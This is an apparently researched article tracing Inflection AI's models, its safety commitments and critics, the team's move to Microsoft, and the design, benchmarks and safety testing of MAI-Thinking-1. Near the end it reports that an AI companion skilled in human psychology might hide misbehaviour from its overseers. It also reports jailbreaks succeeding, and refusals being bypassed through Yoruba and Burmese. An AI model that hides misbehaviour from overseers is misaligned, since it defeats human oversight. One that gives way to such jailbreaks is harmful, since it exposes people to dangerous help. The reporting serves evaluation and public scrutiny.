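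The usual remedy is a scaling factor. If the program multiplies that gradient by 1,024, the result is 0.512, which the format rounds to 0.5. Dividing by 1,024 then gives about 0.00049, an error of just over 2%. Small rounding errors like this one usually don't harm training, but a badly chosen factor can ruin a run.

"Mixed precision" means that only part of the arithmetic uses 8 bits. This is usually the multiplication of large grids of numbers, which takes most of the computing time, while more sensitive steps such as updating the parameters use 16 or 32 bits. Inflection did not publish which steps it ran in fp8, how it chose its scaling factors, or whether it had compared the results with 16-bit training. Fp8 is still the most specific technical choice the company disclosed about any of its models, and the finished model is evidence that the method worked at this scale.

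### How long the run took

Inflection did not say how long the training lasted, but its figures allow an estimate, starting with the speed of one GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs* gives a peak fp8 speed of 87.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second for the planned cluster, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. That figure appears to count a hardware shortcut for skipping zeros, which ordinary training does not use. Without the shortcut, the speed is half that, about 2 × 10¹⁵ per GPU.

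The second number is utilisation, the share of the peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At an assumed 35%, the whole cluster performs

5,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second,

and the run takes

10²⁵ / (3.5 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 33 days.

At fp8 speed, the training run would take 46 days with 25% utilisation and 23 days with 50%. At 16-bit speed and 35% utilisation, it would take 66 days, so fp8 could have saved up to a month. The real saving was probably smaller because some steps used higher precision.

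The model's size is less certain. The Decoder reported 175 billion parameters, but Inflection's post does not give that figure. If it is correct, the 6ND rule implies about 9.5 trillion training tokens, or 54 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Training a smaller model on more text would fit Inflection's stated aim of making Inflection-2 cheap to run. The company said it cost less to run than Inflection-1, despite being several times larger, because of better software and a move from older A100 GPUs to H100s.

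### Results against PaLM 2 and GPT-4

Inflection called Inflection-2 the second most capable language model in the world, after GPT-4. It said the model was in the same compute class as PaLM 2 Large, Google's leading model at the time, and beat it on most standard tests. *Gemini* (Gemini Team, Google, 2023) lists several of their scores side by side. The table adds Inflection-1's scores.

| Test | Inflection-1 | Inflection-2 | PaLM 2 Large | GPT-4 |
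|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 72.7% | 79.6% | 78.4% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K | 62.9% | 81.4% | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.7% | 34.8% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| HellaSwag | 85.8% | 89.0% | 86.8% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | 35.4% | 44.5% | – | 67.0% |

The results have clearly improved since June, particularly in mathematics. The leads over PaLM 2 are small, and the developers did not always put the same number of worked examples in the prompt, so the two models look about equal. GPT-4 was far ahead on every test in the table.

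The claim to second place is weaker. It holds for MMLU, where Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 78.5%. But Claude 2 scored well above Inflection-2 on GSM8K (88.0%) and HumanEval (70.0%), and even GPT-3.5 did better on HumanEval. Inflection wrote that code and mathematics had not been an explicit focus of the training, which is consistent with Pi's purpose, but a ranking of the world's most capable models has to take both into account.

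HellaSwag scores were also easy to influence. The Gemini Team found that a hundred extra training steps on web pages related to the test raised its largest model's score to 96.0%, compared with 87.8% without those steps on a slightly different version of the test. Inflection disclosed nothing about its data, so its HellaSwag score is hard to interpret. In December 2023, the month after Inflection's announcement, Google reported that the same Gemini model scored 83.7% on MMLU under the conditions Inflection had used.

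### Inflection-2.5

On 7 March 2024 Inflection released Inflection-2.5 to all users of Pi. The company claimed that the model reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. By the same measure, Inflection-1 had reached 72% with 4% of the compute.

Neither percentage is easy to check. The programmer Willison (2024) said he had not known that GPT-4's training compute was public. Averaging a model's scores as percentages of GPT-4's also makes a weak model look better than it is. On MMLU, for example, guessing scores about 25%, which is 29% of GPT-4's score.

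Forty percent of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's training compute is about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, roughly the same as for Inflection-2. The improvement therefore probably came from better data or methods, not from a much larger run. Inflection did not say whether it had trained a new model from scratch or continued training the old one. According to The Decoder, it had planned in November to release a model about ten times larger within six months, but Inflection-2.5 does not appear to be that model.

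Inflection's most useful contribution here was correcting MT-Bench, a test of language models. The test has 80 two-part questions, and another language model grades the answers, using reference solutions for subjects such as mathematics. Inflection found that nearly a quarter of the examples in reasoning, mathematics and coding had wrong reference solutions or flawed premises, so a model could lose marks for a correct answer. The company had an interest in the correction, since it said its model's results on the corrected test were closer to what it expected. But it published the corrected questions, so others could check them.

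Twelve days after the release, Microsoft announced that Simonyan and Suleyman were joining it. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, concluded from Pi that pre-training was necessary but not sufficient, and that for products the later stages "may be everything" (Fortune, *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race*, 2024). This went further than Inflection's own view of training.

### Safety commitments and their critics

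In July 2023 Inflection, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the US government (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). The companies agreed, among other things, to test the security of their systems before release, share information about risks and invest in cybersecurity, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). Inflection later said it had been the first to sign.

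A month later, Nikola Jurkovic criticised Inflection on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Jurkovic argued that the company's computing power, funding and plans put it in the same group as OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, but that it seemed to put less effort into safety. It did not seem to have a sizable safety team or to acknowledge existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

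The charge about existential risk was too strong. In *The precautionary principle* (2023), published with the July commitments, Inflection AI had written that AI might overtake people at every cognitive task within a decade, and had called keeping such systems under human control "the great challenge before us". The company did not mention extinction, but loss of control is one of the main existential risks that worry critics like Jurkovic. The point about staffing is harder to dismiss. Inflection said it had a dedicated safety team but not how large it was, and the whole company had employed only about 30 people that May.

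Inflection gave a fuller answer in October, when the UK government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), asked leading companies for their policies in nine areas. In *Our Policy on Frontier Safety (Inflection)* (2023), the company promised to scale up its models in phases and check at each step that they were safe. Its safety team was independent of the product and technical teams and could delay a launch or cancel a feature. Outside experts, including mental health professionals, red-teamed the models by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. The company was also investigating whether its models could help someone make biological weapons.

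The policy sets no condition for stopping a training run. A model that failed the company's tests could not launch, but Inflection could still train a larger one. The policy also had no capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every policy the research group had studied in 2024 used them. Three weeks after the policy, Inflection announced Inflection-2 and invited applicants to help it "scale 100x from here". The post has one paragraph on safety and no results from safety tests. Inflection had promised a technical paper on the subject in June and again in July, and in October it still described the paper as its next milestone.

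Matthew Gray raised another objection, about Pi itself, in a comment on *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, also on LessWrong. He thought that Inflection had said the right things about red-teaming and security in its policy but had ignored the risks of building an AI companion. He argued that a system that specialised in human psychology might become better at hiding misbehaviour from the people in charge of it. Another commenter doubted that such a system would understand people any better than a model trained on many books. Neither cited tests of Pi or any other companion. Inflection had planned to publish its own research on the psychological and social risks in early 2024.

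## Microsoft AI, 2024–2026: the move and the models since

### The move to Microsoft

On 19 March 2024, Satya Nadella told Microsoft's employees that Simonyan and Suleyman were joining to form Microsoft AI. Simonyan became its chief scientist and reported to Suleyman, its chief executive. Microsoft wrote that "several members" of the Inflection team were coming with them, but Fortune (2024) reported that it was hiring most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. Inflection gave up Pi as a consumer business and turned to selling AI software to companies.

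Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use its models, but did not buy the company. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a merger, which gave it the power to intervene. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too small a competitor for its loss to matter much.

### The limit on Microsoft's own models

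Microsoft's contract with OpenAI at first limited the models Microsoft AI could train. It barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) on its own, and capped the compute, measured in FLOPs, that Microsoft could use to train a model. The cap's value is not public.

In August 2025, under this contract, Microsoft released the group's first large language model of its own, MAI-1-preview. It is a mixture of experts trained on about 15,000 H100 GPUs, three times as many as Inflection had used for Inflection-2. Microsoft did not say how long the training took, so the total compute is unknown. The model entered at 13th place in the text ranking of LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models.

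Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract in October 2025, allowing Microsoft to pursue general intelligence alone or with other partners. The contract still limited compute only if Microsoft built such systems with OpenAI's intellectual property, and the companies described the limit as well above the scale of the leading models of the day. Suleyman told Fortune that Microsoft was now free to pursue its own superintelligence while still working closely with OpenAI. He expected Microsoft to take several years to become fully self-sufficient, and he declined to say how many GPUs his team had.

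### The superintelligence team

Microsoft announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025, a few days after the new contract. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft provides update on its AI efforts following OpenAI partnership change* (2025) described superintelligence as a hypothetical AI that would outperform people across a broad range of tasks. Suleyman called his version "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced AI that serves people and stays under their control. Simonyan became the team's chief scientist, and Axios reported that he and other core researchers at Microsoft AI would shift their focus to it.

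Simonyan's position in late 2026 is less clear, because the last dated confirmation of his role is from the reports of 6 November 2025. Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, as a corporate vice president under Suleyman, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. By August 2026 Foley described Farhadi as the team's leader. That does not imply that Simonyan had left, since leader and chief scientist are different posts.

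### MAI-Thinking-1

The team's main language model so far is MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft announced on 2 June 2026 and released as a public preview in August. It is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The main source on it is Microsoft AI's 109-page technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, which gives far more detail than anything Inflection published.

The title page credits "The Microsoft AI Team", and the table of contents lists no section on contributors, so it is unknown whether Simonyan chose the design, supervised the people who did, or had little to do with it. It is also uncertain whether he was still chief scientist when the main training run began. The books and journals in the training data run to March 2026, so the main run probably started no earlier than that, four months after the last confirmation that he held the post. Several of the methods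 resemble ones in papers he co-wrote at DeepMind, but by 2026 they were common across the field.

**The mixture of experts.** Between its attention layers, which link each token to earlier ones, a transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In every second feed-forward layer, MAI-Thinking-1 has 512 experts instead of one network. For a token whose internal representation is x, such a layer works as follows:

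1. A small network, the router, scores all 512 experts on x and picks the best eight.
2. The layer compresses x to less than half its length, which reduces the data that GPUs have to exchange, and sends the result to the GPUs that hold those eight experts.
3. Each chosen expert Eᵢ processes it. The layer adds up the outputs, using weights gᵢ from the router's scores, and expands the sum to full length.

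With V for the compression and U for the expansion, the output is

y = U · Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(Vx).

The model has 962 billion parameters, all of which have to fit in memory, but it uses only 34.7 billion of them, or 3.6%, for any one token. A router can start sending most tokens to a few experts, so Microsoft added a penalty for uneven use to the loss. Several sudden rises in the loss early in training coincided with tokens being concentrated in a few experts, mostly on code, but the loss recovered without intervention.

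In 2022, Simonyan and his co-authors recommended routing only for models with up to 1.3 billion active parameters. MAI-Thinking-1 has 27 times as many.

Pre-training covered 30 trillion tokens, 55% of them computer code. Two further stages, which Microsoft calls mid-training, added 3.55 trillion tokens with more science and mathematics and taught the model to handle longer texts. Microsoft had only about 300 billion tokens of good mathematical text, so it repeated them more than five times on average.

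Microsoft stressed that it avoided distillation from other companies' models. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is a quick way to improve a model because a strong model's answers are cleaner examples than most human text. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) argued that a model trained this way is tied to the design choices of the model it imitates and adapts poorly to new situations. The company left language-model output out of the pre-training data and tried to filter out AI-written web pages. It used language models to clean some of the data, but they could only keep or delete text. The company did distil from its own models. It trained three specialists, for science, coding and general helpfulness, and then trained the final model on their outputs. Outsiders can't check the claim about other companies' models, because Microsoft did not release the data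 or the full list of sources.

Microsoft also published details about 8-bit training of the kind Inflection had withheld. It used fp8 for most of the large multiplications in the forward pass and for the gradients passed back between layers. It computed the weight gradients in 16 bits and kept sensitive parts, including the router and the stored parameters, in 32 bits. It based each scaling factor on the largest value from the previous 1,024 steps.

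### The scaling ladder

A design change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Microsoft therefore tested changes on a "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size with the same proportions. The number of layers determines almost everything else about each model's dimensions. For example, the length of each token's representation is the number of layers times 256/3, which gives 1,024 for 12 layers and 6,656 for 78.

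| Model | Layers | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| L12 | 12 | 0.365 billion | 3.9 billion |
| L30 | 30 | 2.6 billion | 58 billion |
| L42 | 42 | 6.1 billion | 159 billion |
| L66 | 66 | 21.7 billion | 615 billion |
| Final model | 78 | 34.7 billion | 962 billion |

In each experiment, every model gets the same number of training tokens per active parameter, usually 100 to 200 for tests of the design. Microsoft described this as close to the Chinchilla optimum, although Chinchilla used 20. The difference probably comes from counting only active parameters, since a mixture of experts has many more parameters to train. At 100 tokens per parameter, training L12 takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, less than one 80,000th of the compute used for the final model.

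Microsoft summarised each comparison in one number, the efficiency gain. It first trained the ladder with the existing design and fitted a scaling law to the losses:

L = AC^(−α) + E.

C is the training cost and E, as in the Chinchilla formula, is the loss that always remains. A and α describe how large the rest of the loss is and how fast it falls. Suppose a new design reaches a loss L′ at a cost C′. Solving the formula for C gives the cost at which the old design would have reached the same loss:

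C = (A / (L′ − E))^(1/α).

The efficiency gain is this amount of compute divided by C′. A value of 1.3 means the old design would have needed 30% more compute to do as well.

The conversion is useful because small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. If α were 0.1, a design that cut the removable part of the loss by 1% would have an efficiency gain of (1/0.99)¹⁰, or about 1.11. The same sensitivity makes the measure fragile to small errors in the fitted E or α.

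Many mixture-of-experts models put experts in every feed-forward layer, but MAI-Thinking-1 puts them in every second one. Microsoft tested two versions of the more common layout, with similar ratios of total to active parameters, on models from L12 to L30. It measured FLOPs and training time relative to its own alternating layout, which was set to 1.

| Layout | Gain per FLOP | Gain per hour |
|---|---|---|
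| Experts in every layer, 8 of 384 active | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Experts in every layer, 7 of 384 active plus one that every token uses | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The second version is slightly better than Microsoft's layout when judged by FLOPs, but it takes about 22% longer to reach the same loss (1/0.82 ≈ 1.22), probably because every expert layer has to send tokens between GPUs and back. Microsoft kept the alternating layout, which is sensible for a company with a fixed cluster. But that choice depends on how well Microsoft had tuned its software for each layout, and the largest model in the test had only a thirteenth of the final model's active parameters.

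Increasing the number of experts also improved efficiency. With eight experts active in each case, the average efficiency gain over a model with 256 experts was about 1.19 with 512 and 1.35 with 1,024. Microsoft chose 512 to balance efficiency gains against the cost of training and running the model.

Results from small models proved misleading when Microsoft compared two mixtures of training data for an earlier generation of models, one with extra science and one with extra code. The science-heavy mixture gave a lower loss on science texts in small models and early in the training of large ones. Midway through two large runs, with 23 billion active parameters and about 20 trillion tokens each, the code-heavy mixture overtook it, even on science. Microsoft suspected the cause was two sources of good but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of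 the other. It thought the large models had exhausted what they could learn from this text, while the small ones had not.

By the 6ND rule, those two runs together took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, almost as much as pre-training the final model. Few laboratories have enough compute to find this out. The result is also good evidence that a ladder has to measure how an advantage changes with size, because a win at one small size is not enough.

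### How much compute the model took

With 30 trillion pre-training tokens and 34.7 billion active parameters, the model saw

(30 × 10¹²) / (34.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 865 tokens per active parameter,

about 43 times Chinchilla's ratio. Microsoft did this on purpose, to keep down the cost of running the model.

For a mixture of experts, N in the 6ND rule is the number of active parameters, because the others do no arithmetic for a given token. With mid-training included, the compute is

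6 × (34.7 × 10⁹) × (33.55 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

This is about 12 times Chinchilla's compute but 30% less than the 10²⁵ FLOPs that Inflection stated for Inflection-2 in 2023. The figure excludes reinforcement learning and all the experiments on the ladder.

Microsoft's hardware figures provide a check on the compute estimate. Pre-training ran on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, each with a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. Interruptions and slowdowns took up 51 hours, or 10% of the total, so the run lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. Microsoft put its utilisation at above 20%. At exactly 20%, the GPUs would have performed 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in the 459 productive hours. The 6ND rule gives 6.2 × 10²⁴ for pre-training alone. The two estimates differ by about 10%, partly because the rule omits the arithmetic of the attention layers.

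### Results

The table compares MAI-Thinking-1 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Scores are percentages. Microsoft took the other models' scores from their developers, so the test conditions may differ.

| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (long programming tasks) | 52.8 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 53.4 | – |
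| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 73.5 | 80.2 | – | 80.8 | 79.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.0 | 66.7 | 75.1 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.0 | – | – | 99.8 | 95.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 90.5 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 89.9 |

In *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the keynote that introduced MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI placed the model "right alongside Opus 4.6" on SWE-Bench Pro. That is accurate, but the gap between the two was wider on the other two programming tests, and MAI-Thinking-1 had the lowest SWE-Bench Pro score of the six models with a result. The claim that it is among the strongest models of its size is also generous. Kimi K2.6, from a family of almost the same size (32 billion active parameters out of a trillion), did better on all seven tests for which both have scores.

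The pre-trained model compares better. Before any reinforcement learning, Microsoft AI measured its loss on private collections of code, science, mathematics and general questions. Its loss was lower than the original Kimi K2's on all four, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger model, did better. This suggests the team was stronger at pre-training than at the later stages, though Moonshot may also have improved its base model by the time of K2.6.

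In 1,276 blind comparisons, human raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, with the rest tied, and preferred Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52% to 43%. They liked MAI-Thinking-1's concise answers and style but found it no more accurate than Sonnet 4.6.

MAI-Thinking-1 was therefore somewhat behind the frontier when it came out, and frontier models have since improved a great deal. By November 2026 Microsoft was comparing its new models with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 reached 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40% of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's at 5% of the price. By its own figures, Microsoft was competing more on price than on ability. Its small coding models follow the same strategy. The *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* lists 138 billion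 parameters, of which 5 billion are active. Microsoft's website still offered MAI-Thinking-1 as its reasoning model.

### Safety testing

Microsoft tested how often MAI-Thinking-1 answered harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. The model balanced the two better than Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight categories of harm. It resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) about as well as Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, though all three models failed on roughly a quarter of the most sophisticated attacks. These were Microsoft's own tests, and the rival models benefited from their providers' safety filters.

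Red teams also attacked the model by hand during development, in more than 2,170 scenarios of five to ten turns each. Later fixes cut the success of these attacks by about 22% in the categories Microsoft had prioritized. A separate Microsoft team and outside contractors found that the model reliably refused some requests in English but would answer them in Yoruba, Burmese and several other languages. Further training closed much, but not all, of that gap. The internal red team did not test the model's use of tools, a significant omission because Microsoft promotes the model for programming work in which it edits files and runs commands.

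Microsoft left structured dangerous-capability evaluations out of scope for the release. These measure how much a model could help someone do serious damage, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, if it did not refuse. Microsoft tested refusals on chemical, biological and nuclear topics, but a refusal is no evidence of whether the model could have helped. This matters more here than for most commercial models because Microsoft said that developers would be able to tune the weights of its models themselves, which can weaken refusals.
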